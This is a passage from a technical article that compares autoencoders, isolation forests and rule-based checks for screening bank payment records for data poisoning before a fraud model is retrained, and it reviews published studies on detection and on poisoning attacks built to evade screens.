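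Adding fields also dilutes the error from a single wrong value. If the network gets one field of 15 wrong by 3 standard deviations and the rest exactly right, the mean squared error is 9/15 = 0.6. With 122 columns, the number Marinacci's data had after encoding, it would be 0.07. A record that was wrong by only 0.3 standard deviations in every column would score 0.09 and rank higher. Autoencoders are therefore better at detecting records that are somewhat wrong in many fields than records with one glaring value. Extra fields can also hide such a value from an isolation forest.

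### Autoencoders and isolation forests on payment data

Several studies have tested the two approaches on the same payments, and neither consistently performs better. The Fraud Detection Handbook reports an AUROC of 0.836 for the autoencoder and 0.808 for the isolation forest on simulated card payments, with average precision of 0.18 and 0.164 respectively. The forest had only 10 trees instead of the usual 100, so such a small gap is weak evidence that the autoencoder is better.

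Karnavou and colleagues reported the largest difference in favour of autoencoders, using 6.9 million card transactions from a Greek bank, made between January 2021 and April 2024. They separated merchants' cards, with a fraud rate of 0.056%, from private individuals' cards, with a rate of 0.072%. The autoencoder compressed each record to two numbers. With fields chosen by the bank's experts, it caught 78% of the frauds on merchants' cards and 85% on individuals' cards, while the isolation forest caught 59% and 48%.

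However, the autoencoder also flagged more genuine payments: 9% in both groups, against 5% and 6% for the forest. On all the merchants' payments, those rates would mean about 620 more frauds caught and 234,000 more false alarms, or nearly 380 extra false alarms for each extra fraud. The comparison is also uneven because Karnavou and colleagues trained one autoencoder on everyone but a separate forest for each cardholder, many of whom may have had little history. They also seem to have set the forest's expected anomaly rate among merchants to 5.6% instead of 0.056%, which would explain its false alarms. They report 11% precision for the autoencoder on individuals' cards, but their other figures imply about 0.7%.

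Their results on the choice of fields are easier to interpret. On individuals' cards, the forest caught 24% of frauds with all the fields and 48% with the experts' selection, while the autoencoder improved only from 83% to 85%. This fits the earlier evidence that useless fields weaken isolation forests, and suggests that they weaken autoencoders less.

Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, compared detectors on online card payments from a large French bank, about 3 million from one country and 20 million from another. They didn't test a plain autoencoder, and the nearest equivalent was NPT-AD, which hides some of a payment's fields, predicts them from the rest, and scores the payment by how wrong the predictions are. They trained each detector on genuine payments from 2018, then tested it on other payments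 from 2018 and on payments from 2020.

| Payments | Measure | Rebuilding method | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cards | AUROC | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Greek bank, merchants | frauds caught / false alarms | 78% / 9% | 59% / 5% |
| Greek bank, individuals | frauds caught / false alarms | 85% / 9% | 48% / 6% |
| French bank, country A, 2018 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.641 |
| French bank, country A, 2020 | AUROC | 0.532 | 0.606 |
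| French bank, country B, 2018 | AUROC | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| French bank, country B, 2020 | AUROC | 0.535 | 0.469 |

The reconstruction method did slightly better than the isolation forest on the 2018 payments. By 2020, both were nearly useless in country B, where the isolation forest did worse than random guessing. LightGBM, a supervised model, did far better than either on the 2018 payments, with AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.935. Its performance also declined over time, but it stayed ahead of both.

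Marinacci looked for accounts suspected of money laundering, rather than individual frauds, in about 3.3 billion transactions from 2024, summarised as 98 features per account per month. The main measure was how many of the known suspicious accounts appeared among the 5,000 highest-scoring ones. The autoencoder clearly beat the isolation forest on companies and other organisations. On private individuals, the forest found more of the suspicious accounts, but it also flagged disproportionately many that investigators had already cleared. Marinacci's explanation is that some features were designed to capture specific laundering patterns, such as money that arrives and leaves within five days. A forest can isolate an account on one such feature, whereas an autoencoder's score depends on all of them.

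Marinacci also trained the same autoencoder seven times from different random starting weights, and the lists of flagged accounts differed a great deal. For organisations, two runs shared on average only 33% of their top 5,000 accounts. Across all seven runs, 18,165 accounts made the top 5,000 at least once, but only 451 made it every time. The number of suspicious accounts found hardly changed between runs, so a bank that looked only at that number wouldn't notice the differences. Whether a screen flags a given poisoned record may therefore depend partly on chance. Averaging the scores of several networks would probably help, though Marinacci didn't test it.

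Like the tests of the isolation forest alone, all these tests measure how well the models detect fraud or money laundering, not how well they detect poisoned records. An attacker who wants to mislead the next fraud model may choose a record's fields differently from one who only wants the money. The labels can also be wrong. Karnavou and colleagues counted a transaction as fraud only if the bank's staff or Mastercard had marked it, and assumed that the rest were normal. Their test therefore treated frauds that everyone missed as genuine payments, though these are the records that enter the training data with the wrong label.

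Thimonier and colleagues give a rough idea of how detectors do on such records. They compared the frauds caught by LightGBM with those caught by ECOD, a simple detector that measures how extreme each field's value is. Their figures for country A imply that LightGBM missed about 53% of the frauds and ECOD caught only about 6% of those LightGBM missed. An autoencoder might do better, because ECOD can't detect unusual combinations of values. But the result suggests that a detector's score on all frauds can greatly overstate how well it would do on those a fraud model has already accepted.

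### Records far from all the others

Giulia's autoencoder can give one of the strangest records in the file the lowest possible anomaly score. Suppose a record shows a transfer of €4,500 and a weekly total of €9,000. Each value is fifty times her average, so the scaled record is (50, 50). The encoder averages this to 50, the decoder returns (50, 50), and the reconstruction error is zero. An isolation forest would isolate this record almost immediately.

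Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, use a version of this example, with normal records on a diagonal line, and show that the problem is general. They start from principal component analysis, an older method that works like a simple autoencoder. It finds the few directions in which the data vary most, keeps each record's position along them, and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, the method rebuilds a record x as xVVᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.

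Now take any record that can be written as a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of positions along the chosen directions. Rebuilding it gives

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so the error is exactly zero. Nothing in the calculation limits the size of c. Starting from the edge of the normal data and moving outward along one of the directions, we can get as far from every training record as we like without any error. In Giulia's case there is one direction, the diagonal, and (50, 50) is simply a distant point on it.

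The same holds for a linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add. A result from 1989 shows that a fully trained one keeps the same directions as principal component analysis. Its encoder may stretch or mix them, but its decoder reverses this, so together they again multiply the record by VVᵀ. The proof assumes that the training data contain no anomalies at all. Cleaner training data therefore wouldn't remove the flaw. (Autoencoders can also learn to rebuild poison that is in their training data, but that is a separate problem.)

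Most practical autoencoders aren't linear. Their units often apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data, units may stop switching between these two behaviors, in which case the network behaves like a linear one and can have the same flaw.

Whether an autoencoder flags an extreme record can depend on chance. Suppose Giulia's two scaled values are normally equal and lie between 0.2 and 3. One network applies ReLU to their average and copies the result to both outputs. Another applies ReLU to 3 minus the average, then subtracts the result from 3 to get both outputs. Both networks reconstruct every normal record perfectly. Given (50, 50), the first returns (50, 50), with no error. The second computes 3 − 50 = −47, which ReLU changes to 0, so it returns (3, 3), with a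 mean squared error of 47² = 2,209. Training could produce either network, and no test on normal records would tell them apart.

Bouman and Heskes then trained small non-linear autoencoders on artificial data with two fields. One network, trained on a single cluster of 100 points, compressed each record to one number. It rebuilt records almost perfectly in a region well outside the cluster, and more accurately there than in much of the cluster itself. The same happened with a curved band of points, even with a larger network.

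The experiments used MNIST images of handwritten digits as their real data, and no real tabular data such as payments. The decoder of an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 generated an image from an unusual point in the middle layer. The image wasn't recognisable as any of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. The effect didn't appear every time, and depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. Sometimes a region with this problem disappeared after one pass of training and reappeared after the next.

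The proof shows that distant records with no reconstruction error exist, but not how often a bank would encounter one. In a record with many fields, a random anomaly is very unlikely to lie along the few directions that the middle layer keeps. More likely cases are records in which every value grows in proportion and records that someone constructs on purpose. Someone tampering with a purchased dataset can more easily construct such a record than a thief with a stolen account, who can't set the aggregated features.

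Taking logarithms of the amounts doesn't fix the problem. It brings the €4,500 transfer much closer to the others, but because the weekly total is always twice the amount, the logarithms of the two still form a nearly straight line, and the record lies on it.

### Records between normal groups

An autoencoder can also rebuild records that fall between two groups of normal ones. Each record for the small firm with supplier payments under €500 and payroll transfers of around €40,000 might contain the amount and the total leaving the account that day, which are usually close. Dividing both fields by €5,000 puts supplier payments near (0.1, 0.1) or below and payroll near (8, 8). A €15,000 transfer on a day with no others is (3, 3), in neither group. A network that averages the two fields and copies the average into both rebuilds this record perfectly.

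Nonlinear autoencoders can have the same problem. The middle layer has to represent both groups, and its values can fall anywhere between them. The decoder turns those in-between values into records too. Because no normal records fall in that gap, reconstruction there doesn't affect the average training error, so training doesn't push the decoder to reconstruct such records badly.

When Bouman and Heskes trained a ReLU network on two separate clusters, it rebuilt an area between them well. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large and very small inputs, removed the distant region in the single-cluster test. But with two clusters, they left a band between the groups where the error was lower than for many, but not all, normal records. On images of the digits 0 and 1, an artificial mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

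This failure seems more important for a screen than the failure on distant records, because almost any check on size would catch a transfer fifty times Giulia's average, and so would an isolation forest. But isolation forests are also weak on lone records between normal groups, so a bank that ran both detectors could still miss the €15,000 transfer.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to narrow the middle layer, which prevents the network from learning to copy any input, normal or not (the "identical shortcut"). Bouman and Heskes accept that this prevents copying, but their own networks still rebuilt anomalies with only one or two numbers in the middle layer. Narrowing reduces the number of directions in which a record can lie far from the normal data and still be rebuilt accurately, but it can't eliminate them.

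A detector can check the middle layer's values as well as the reconstruction error. Giulia's normal records produce middle values between 0.2 and 3, while (50, 50) produces 50, so a check for values in sparse regions would flag it. The record (0.5, 2.5) would pass that check, with a middle value of 1.5, but its reconstruction error would reveal it. In this example, each check catches the record that the other misses.

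Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that measuring distance and density in the middle layer doesn't always work, because an anomaly's values there can lie close to those of normal data. The best-known method of this kind, DAGMM, trains an autoencoder together with a model of which middle-layer values are common. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a benchmark in which DAGMM came second to last at finding global anomalies and nearest neighbours came first. Global anomalies lie far from all the other data, so a density check should be best at finding them.

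Memory modules restrict the decoder instead. The network stores a set of typical patterns from the training data and can rebuild a record only from those, so it has no pattern from which to rebuild (50, 50). According to Bouman and Heskes, this limits how well the network rebuilds distant records, but it also makes the network much worse at rebuilding in general and harder to train. For a bank, that would probably mean more false alarms on customers whose habits are legitimate but rare.

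A normalised autoencoder has a different training objective, which treats the reconstruction error as a measure of how improbable a record is. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the network can't give a low error to every possible record, so training has to raise the error where there are no data as well as lower it where there are. This addresses the cause of both failures more directly than the other remedies. Bouman and Heskes single it out as an example of limiting what a network can rebuild beyond its training data, but they didn't test it themselves.

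Changing the last layer is an easier but partial fix. A sigmoid output can only produce values between 0 and 1, so the network can't rebuild a scaled value of 50. Karnavou and colleagues used a sigmoid output at the Greek bank. Marinacci's network and the one in the Fraud Detection Handbook combine ReLU units with an unlimited output, the combination most vulnerable to distant records. A sigmoid protects only against values outside the range the bank used for scaling, not against records between groups.

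Despite these remedies, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (Bouman, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work with Heskes, calls autoencoders unreliable anomaly detectors because nothing guarantees that anomalies are harder to rebuild. For tabular data, the thesis recommends nearest neighbours and the extended isolation forest, based on *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, a comparison by Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes covering 33 detectors and 52 datasets. Calling autoencoders unreliable may be too harsh for everyday fraud detection, where they do about as well as forests and sometimes better. The criticism is more persuasive for poisoned records, because an attacker can look for records that a detector happens to rebuild well.

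A bank that uses an autoencoder anyway can look for those records first, which Bouman and Heskes call good practice. If the middle layer has only one or two numbers, the bank can decode a grid of values into artificial records and check whether any record with a low error is far from all the real ones. A wider layer has too many combinations to try, so Bouman and Heskes suggest an optimisation method that adjusts the middle values step by step to find such a record. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Since these regions can appear and disappear during training, the bank would have to repeat the search every time it retrained the autoencoder.

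## Adding rules on time, amount and location

An isolation forest and an autoencoder can both miss the small firm's €15,000 transfer because it falls between two groups of ordinary payments. A much simpler rule would catch it by flagging any payment in a range of amounts that the firm has never used. Bank staff write such rules in advance. Banks have long run them on live payments, and can run them again on stored records before retraining a fraud model.

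### Building and tuning a rule

The most familiar rule on amounts flags payments more than a set number of standard deviations above the customer's average. Giulia's transfers average €90 with a standard deviation of €40, so a limit of three standard deviations flags anything over €210. The bank can tune the limit by trying it on last month's payments. If the limit flags 2,000 payments and staff can check only 500, the bank raises it.

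This rule needs more history than many customers have. If the bank includes the payment itself in the average and standard deviation, the largest of n payments can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the average. For ten payments that is 2.85, so a limit of three standard deviations can't flag any payment, however large, on an account with ten or fewer. Using only earlier payments avoids this but can make the rule far too strict. A customer whose first three payments were €49, €50 and €51 has a standard deviation of €1, so the rule would flag a payment of €54.

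Averages also describe some customers badly. Suppose nine in ten of the firm's payments are about €300 and the tenth is a €40,000 payroll transfer. The average is then €4,270 and the standard deviation about €11,900, so the €15,000 transfer is only 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Averaging times of day can also mislead, since payments at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. average out to noon.

Counting works better in both cases. In *BankSealer*, Carminati, Caron and colleagues describe a system that counts how often each customer's past payments fell in each range of amounts and each part of the day. It also counts the countries the customer connected from and sent money to. A leading Italian bank later used the system. In its basic form, it scores a new payment by adding up ln(1/frequency) over all the fields. If Giulia made 40 of her last 50 payments in the evening and one at night, another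 evening payment adds ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 to the score and another night payment adds ln(1/0.02) = 3.91. The IP address and the recipient's account number get half the weight of the other fields because they vary so much. Like the isolation forest, this score can miss an unusual combination of common values, because it treats each field separately.

Other rules apply to several payments together. BankSealer adds up each customer's payments and raises the score when the total or the daily number is more than one standard deviation above the customer's past average. *Hybrid Detection of Anomalies in Financial Transactions* (Stavrositu, Barbu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a card used more than five times in 60 seconds for small amounts, which often means a thief is testing whether the card works.

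Habits change, so old payments should gradually count for less. BankSealer shrinks the old counts every month. With its published setting and a window of 12 months, a payment keeps about 66% of its weight after one month and 8% after six. Reducing the weight faster leads to fewer false alarms after a customer moves house or changes jobs, but it lets a few recent false records change the customer's limits sooner.

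### Limits for the whole bank or for each customer

A single limit for the whole bank is easy to run, but if the bank flags every transfer above €10,000, it will flag the firm's payroll every month and miss a €2,000 theft from Giulia, even though that amount is 22 times her average.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on 718,927 real transfers, using BankSealer with either a separate profile for each customer or one profile for the whole bank. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers designed realistic ones with the bank's staff and added them to the final month. The table shows how many of these frauds were among the highest-scoring 1% of payments.

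| Type of fraud | Own profile, enough history | Own profile, all customers | One profile for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login, foreign connection and recipient | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Redirected transfer, foreign recipient | 81% | 69% | 77% |
| Redirected transfer, domestic recipient | 45% | 30% | 18% |

A large transfer from a foreign connection to a foreign account is unusual for almost anyone, so the bank-wide profile detected nearly all of these. A redirected transfer to a domestic account may be unusual only for that customer. Individual profiles did much better on these transfers, but still missed more than half. They also lost much of their advantage when the test included customers with little history, who are common in the dataset because it has fewer than eight transfers per customer over nine months. For these customers, BankSealer uses the profiles of similar customers,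 a compromise between an individual limit and a bank-wide one.

Limits on totals and on the number of payments per day helped most with small thefts repeated every day. When the recipient was domestic, scoring each payment separately found only 35–41% of these frauds, even for customers with enough history. The limits on repeated payments identified 68–74% of the affected customers. Identifying a customer is easier than identifying every fraudulent payment, since one alarm is enough for a whole series, but it may be the more useful measure for a screen because the bank can then hold all of that account's recent records.

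### Facts that are not in the data

Rules can use facts that a detector cannot learn from the records. Stavrositu and colleagues describe a card that makes one payment in Bucharest and another in New York a few minutes later. Each record may be ordinary, so an isolation forest that scores them one at a time is unlikely to flag either. But the cities are about 7,600 kilometres apart, so a customer who made both payments within ten minutes would have had to travel at about 46,000 kilometres per hour or more. A rule that flags anything faster than an airliner, at roughly 900 kilometres per hour, catches this. It also raises false alarms, for example when a customer's internet connection runs through a server in another country.

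A travel limit set at an airliner's maximum speed doesn't depend on the bank's archive, so poisoned records can't shift it, whereas a limit based on a customer's average spending changes whenever someone adds false payments to the customer's history.

The drawback is that someone has to think of each rule and keep it up to date. Stavrositu and colleagues define night as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and note that such definitions may not suit other regions or customer groups. A nurse who works night shifts, for example, would often trigger that rule.

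### Combining the checks

Suppose a bank has three checks, each of which catches 40% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the bank flags a record when any check fires, it catches 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of bad records. If it requires all three to fire, it catches only 0.4³ = 6.4%. The table shows the results of these options for 100,000 records, 100 of them poisoned.

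| Flag a record if | Bad records caught | Good records flagged | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular check fires | 40% | 1% | 40 caught, 999 false alarms |
| Any of the three fires | 78.4% | 2.97% | 78 caught, 2,967 false alarms |
| At least two fire | 35.2% | 0.03% | 35 caught, 30 false alarms |
| All three fire | 6.4% | 0.0001% | 6 caught, about 0.1 false alarms |

Requiring two checks seems to be the best option, since it catches nearly as many poisoned records as one check with about 3% of the false alarms. The "any" option is weaker than it looks because it flags three times as many good records as a single check. If the single check were loosened until it also flagged 2.97% of good records, making the comparison fair, it would catch more than 40% of the poisoned ones.

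A bank can also combine scores instead of yes-or-no answers, but it has to put them on a common scale first. Isolation forest scores never exceed 1, while one of the example autoencoders for Giulia's payments gave the record (50, 50) an error of 2,209. If the bank added the scores without rescaling them, the total would depend almost entirely on the autoencoder.

One solution is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that every detector's scores run from 0 to 1. But a single extreme record can push all the other scores close to 0. If someone mistypes an amount and the highest error in the file becomes 2,209, a record with an error of 4 gets a scaled score of about 0.002, even if its error is the second highest of 100,000 records. Ranking the records avoids this, because the same record would get 0.99999 and the mistyped one would get 1. But ranks discard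 the size of the gaps between scores, so the top record in a normal month scores as high as the top record during an attack.

Once the scores are on one scale, the bank can average them or give some checks more weight. Averaging works well when all the checks measure roughly the same thing and each makes random errors, but badly when only one check can detect the problem. If an impossible-travel rule has a weight of 0.2 and fires on a record that scores as normal on every other check, that record gains only 0.2 and may stay below the threshold. For a rule that is rarely wrong, it makes more sense to hold the record whenever the rule fires, regardless of the other scores.

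Some combined scores also suit detecting fraud better than detecting poisoning. BankSealer multiplies its anomaly score by the amount, so that analysts see the most expensive frauds first. A €5,000 payment with a score of 1 therefore ranks above a €50 payment with a score of 6 (5,000 against 300). This order makes little sense for training data, because a mislabelled €50 payment can affect the next fraud model as much as a mislabelled €5,000 one.

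Another option is to give a detector the rules' results as extra fields. Passing on the number behind a rule, such as 2.25 standard deviations, keeps more information than a yes or no. Carcillo, Kessaci and colleagues (2019) instead combined anomaly scores with a supervised model for card fraud. A supervised model can learn from past frauds how much each score matters, but in a screen for poisoned records someone has to choose the weights by judgement.

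### Checks that miss the same records

The figures for three independent checks are close to a best case. If half the poisoned records are ordinary in every field, no check can catch them. If each check independently catches 80% of the other half, it still catches 40% overall, but flagging a record when any of the three fires catches only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 49.6%, instead of the 78.4% expected with full independence. More checks of the same kind cannot bring the total above 50%.

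False alarms overlap too. When Giulia goes on holiday, she might pay a large hotel bill late at night from a foreign connection, and set off the rules on amount, time and location together. If one good record in 1,000 is like this, requiring all three checks to fire gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the rate in the table.

Checks are more likely to fail together if they use the same fields. If an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a rule all depend on the amount, they will probably all miss a false record with an ordinary amount. A bank therefore gains more from checking new information, such as whether the customer has paid this recipient before, than from applying another algorithm to the same fields.

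### Published combinations

Stavrositu and colleagues combined rules with three detectors: an autoencoder, the local outlier factor and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data are around a record and around its neighbours. The SVM draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever falls outside. The final score weighted the autoencoder at 40% and the other two detectors at 30% each. The test data were 2,512 synthetic payments from 495 accounts. The payments had no fraud labels, so nobody could calculate how many frauds the system caught.

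The results show that agreement between checks can easily mislead. Stavrositu and colleagues treat the 24 payments that all three detectors flagged as high-confidence anomalies, but the SVM flagged every payment in the dataset, so these were just the payments that the other two agreed on. Those two flagged 126 payments each and would have agreed on about six by chance (126 × 126 / 2,512). They agreed on more than that, but both used the same five fields, including the amount and the account balance, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

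The rules add less confirmation than they seem to. The irregular-timing rule, which flags any payment made more than a day after the account's previous one, fired on 22 of the 24 payments. Giulia makes about two transfers a week, so most of her payments would trigger it. The amount rule flagged no payment on its own. Its limit was three standard deviations and the accounts averaged only five payments each, so if the calculation included the payment being tested, the rule could not have fired on most accounts.

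In *Confidence-Aware Ensemble Anomaly Detection for Financial Transaction Fraud*, Harlalka, Prajapat and colleagues combined an isolation forest, the local outlier factor and a one-class SVM, using a sample of 100,000 real online payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset. Combining the detectors' scores by rank gave an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.678 for min-max scaling. Another version, which gave each detector a different third of the fields, had an AUROC of 0.686. However, the 7% of payments it scored highest included 25.6% of the frauds, against 21.8% for the ranked version. This fits the idea that checks should use different information, although the two versions also combined the scores differently.

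In the version with separate fields, a payment's score falls when the detectors rank it differently. The formula is the average rank × (1 − the standard deviation of the ranks) + 0.2 × that standard deviation. Suppose two detectors give a payment the top rank of 1 and the third gives it 0.1. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the payment scores about 0.49. A payment that all three rank at 0.6, barely above the middle, scores 0.6 and is therefore treated as more suspicious than the first. This is a serious flaw in a screen, because the main reason to use several detectors is that one may catch what another misses.

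Harlalka and colleagues also report a much higher AUROC of 0.832, which they got by training a generative model on known frauds and adding its synthetic frauds to the data. A bank with no known poisoned records couldn't train a similar model to generate them.

In *A Hybrid Anomaly Detection Framework Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*, Shanaa combined an autoencoder and an isolation forest with XGBoost and a random forest, which both use many decision trees to learn from labelled examples. The study used the public set of 284,807 real card payments. XGBoost alone had a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 94.1%. Adding the other three models left recall unchanged and raised precision to 95.7%.

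Those percentages match a test set with 120 frauds, of which XGBoost caught 111 with 7 false alarms and the combination caught 111 with 5. The whole gain from three extra models would then be two fewer false alarms. By the same arithmetic, the isolation forest alone caught 114 frauds, but with about 5,800 false alarms. A reviewer called the combination's improvement over XGBoost marginal. Shanaa replied that even small gains in precision can save a bank many false alerts. That is true at scale, but a difference of two payments is weak evidence of a gain. The paper also suggests that its method of creating extra fraud examples helps against data poisoning, but it doesn't test this.

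Hajek, Abedin and Sivarajah (2022) found that combining several anomaly detectors with XGBoost gave the best results on standard measures, but XGBoost with a simple method of balancing the data saved the most money. This is another reason not to assume that a more elaborate system is better.

### Fields the payer controls

None of these three combined systems was tested against an adversary, who would start with the fields easiest to choose. Anyone who makes a payment decides its time and amount, so a thief who knows that Giulia usually sends about €90 in the evening can do the same.

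The 2018 study of BankSealer did include such a test. Carminati and colleagues simulated thieves who knew how the system worked and imitated their victims' habits. In the hardest cases, the 1% of payments with the highest scores contained only about a fifth of the frauds. The rules still helped, but to catch every fraud the bank would have had to review the top 5% of payments when customers had enough history, and the top 11% when the test also included customers with little history. The limits on totals and daily numbers did worst because the thieves kept below them. The test covered only evasion, so it doesn't show whether thieves could poison a later model.

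Defenders of rules can reply that even these thieves could choose only the amount and the time. Whether Giulia has paid the recipient before is much harder to fake, and a rule can check it. That check isn't enough on its own, since she had never paid her plumber before either, but a new account that several unrelated customers start paying in the same week is much more suspicious.

Device and location are less dependable. They help if a thief logs in from another computer, but malware on Giulia's own computer uses her device and connection, so those fields look normal.

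Repeating the bank's live rules on stored records also does little to catch false records that came in as payments, because those records have already passed the same rules. The bank gains more by using what it has learned since. On the day of a transfer, the recipient's account may have been new, with nothing known against it, but by the next retraining, six other customers may have paid it, or another bank may have closed it for fraud.

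## Must harmful records look unusual?

Screening makes sense if harmful records stand out. One reason to expect this is that an attacker who controls only a few records in a large archive needs each one to influence the model strongly. The most influential records tend to lie far from all the others, so a detector that removes distant records would remove the most dangerous ones. Critics reply that an attacker who expects screening can accept less influence per record, keep the records ordinary and still do enough damage.

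An average shows how leverage works. Adding one payment of €x to n payments that average €m moves the average by (x − m)/(n + 1). If a bank holds 1,000 payments averaging €90, a single false payment has to be €10,100 to raise the average by €10, and almost any detector would flag it. If a screen removes every payment above €210, ten false payments of €210 raise the average by only €1.19 (10 × 120/1,010). The screen misses those ten payments, but it limits how much they can raise the average.

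### Poison made with no screen in mind

The simplest fraud and spam models are linear. They multiply each field by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, and in many linear models the penalty for a record grows without limit as its total moves further to the wrong side of the cut-off. One extreme enough false record can therefore outweigh many genuine ones.

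In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice and colleagues searched for the most damaging record to add to a set of 50 artificial records with two fields each. The damage kept growing as the added record moved away from the original 50, so the search ended at the edge of the allowed range of values.

They then tested screening on real data, against an attacker who knew the model and its training data but did not account for screening. On Spambase, a public collection of emails, they trained the model on 200 emails and used another 200 trusted ones to build separate detectors for spam and good email. The model's error was 11.2% on clean data and 19.5% after they added 40 poisoned emails. A detector that compares each email with a few trusted ones brought the error back to 11.6%. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, the same share of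 poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best detectors reduced it to about 7%, still nearly twice the clean rate.

### Ordinary records with the wrong label

Paudice and colleagues also tried a much cruder attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen genuine emails. Random flips did less damage than the "optimal" poison when there was no screen, but more damage when there was one.

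| Attack on Spambase, 20% poison | Error, no screen | Error, screened | Share of the added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 11.3% | – |
| "Optimal" poison | 19.5% | 11.6% | 95% |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% | 46% |

An email with a flipped label is hard to catch because its contents are genuine. It looks odd only next to other emails with the same label, and the screen caught some flips because it had a separate detector for each label. An isolation forest or autoencoder that runs on the whole archive ignores labels, so it can't make this comparison. If an employee relabels fifty known frauds as legitimate, the other fields stay the same, and so do the scores. A bank could instead run the detector only on records labelled legitimate. The detector would then compare the fifty frauds with genuine payments, but it would still miss any frauds that resemble those payments.

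Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent experiment on financial records in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. They flipped 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000,000 insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. The share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%, and its precision fell from 79% to 38%.

It is hard to know how reliable these figures are. Kure and colleagues say in one place that they flipped 5% of the fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of the labels on both fraudulent and legitimate claims. Their results on clean data imply that roughly 2% of the claims were fraudulent, so the first version would mean about 1,000 false labels and the second about 50,000. They also report that the poisoned model classified 74.5% of claims correctly, but its precision, recall and false-alarm rate together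 imply about 95%. Finally, they describe flipping the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test labels may also be wrong, which would distort the measured drop.

The abstract also says that anomaly detection and other defences restored accuracy by 15–20% on average, but the paper contains no results for any defence. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that wrong labels can damage a fraud model, but it doesn't show that screening can find them.

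### Poison designed around a screen

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested what happens when an attacker has a reason to avoid detection. They began with an existing attack that targeted a linear model without accounting for screening. For each of three public datasets (emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), they mixed two poisoned records with 40 genuine ones and ranked all 42 by how unusual they looked. An isolation forest, a one-class SVM and a simple distance check all ranked the poisoned records as the most unusual in every dataset.

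They then changed the attacker's aim from causing as much damage as possible to maximising

damage − φ × unusualness

φ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding. If φ is 0, the attack is the same as the original, and if it is very large, the poisoned records blend in but do little damage. In the experiments, the penalty was zero for any record close enough to a genuine one and infinite for any record further away.

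With this penalty, the detectors mostly stopped ranking the poison first, and in most cases gave it a much lower score. Because the penalty used only distance, it also made the poison harder for the isolation forest to detect, although it wasn't designed against a forest. Poison that no longer ranked first among the 42 records could still be caught, since a bank that flagged the top 10% would hold the four highest-ranked records.

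Frederickson and colleagues also varied how far the attacker could stray from the genuine data. In general, more damaging records had higher outlier scores, whichever dataset and detector the researchers used. This trade-off between strength and detectability means a screen can be useful even when it catches nothing, because an attacker who evades it generally has to use less damaging records.

A small test with artificial data shows this most clearly. It used 50 genuine records and one poisoned one, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Without a screen, the poisoned record cut the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a screen that removed any record more than a set distance from its nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% for distance limits of 1, 3 and 5.

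To do this much damage, the attacker had to keep the record inside the limit, where the screen couldn't detect it. The limit still prevented about three-quarters of the damage, cutting the loss from 8.3 percentage points to about 2. When the attacker went beyond the limit, the screen removed the record and the damage disappeared. A bank that judged this screen by how many poisoned records it flagged would have given it a score of zero and might have switched it off.

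A tight limit also removes genuine records when customers' habits change, and these are the most important records for training the next model.

Frederickson and colleagues also argue that poisoned records are easier to detect when the model is more robust. If no single record can change the model much, the attacker has to use more extreme records to do the same damage. This is a general argument that they didn't test directly.

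### Groups of records and fixed limits

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang ran larger tests, and the detectors did much worse. They tested five detectors one at a time. Each removed the most unusual 5% of records with each label, and the attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the genuine ones. The detectors stopped every earlier attack tested but often failed against new attacks that the researchers designed to evade them.

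Their attacks exploit two different weaknesses. Some detectors are so sensitive to individual records that a few new ones can change what counts as normal. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, misses a small, tight group of false records, because each has the others close by. (Grouping also helps records hide from an isolation forest, but only if the group makes up a large enough share of each tree's sample.)

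Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear model, grouping poisoned records does not weaken an attack, even though the attacker can no longer spread them over the most useful places. Repeated copies of just two records, one for each label, can have any effect on the model that a scattered set can. The proof assumes that the screen's limits stay fixed and that any point between two permitted records is also permitted. Deleting exact duplicates helps little, because near-copies work almost as well.

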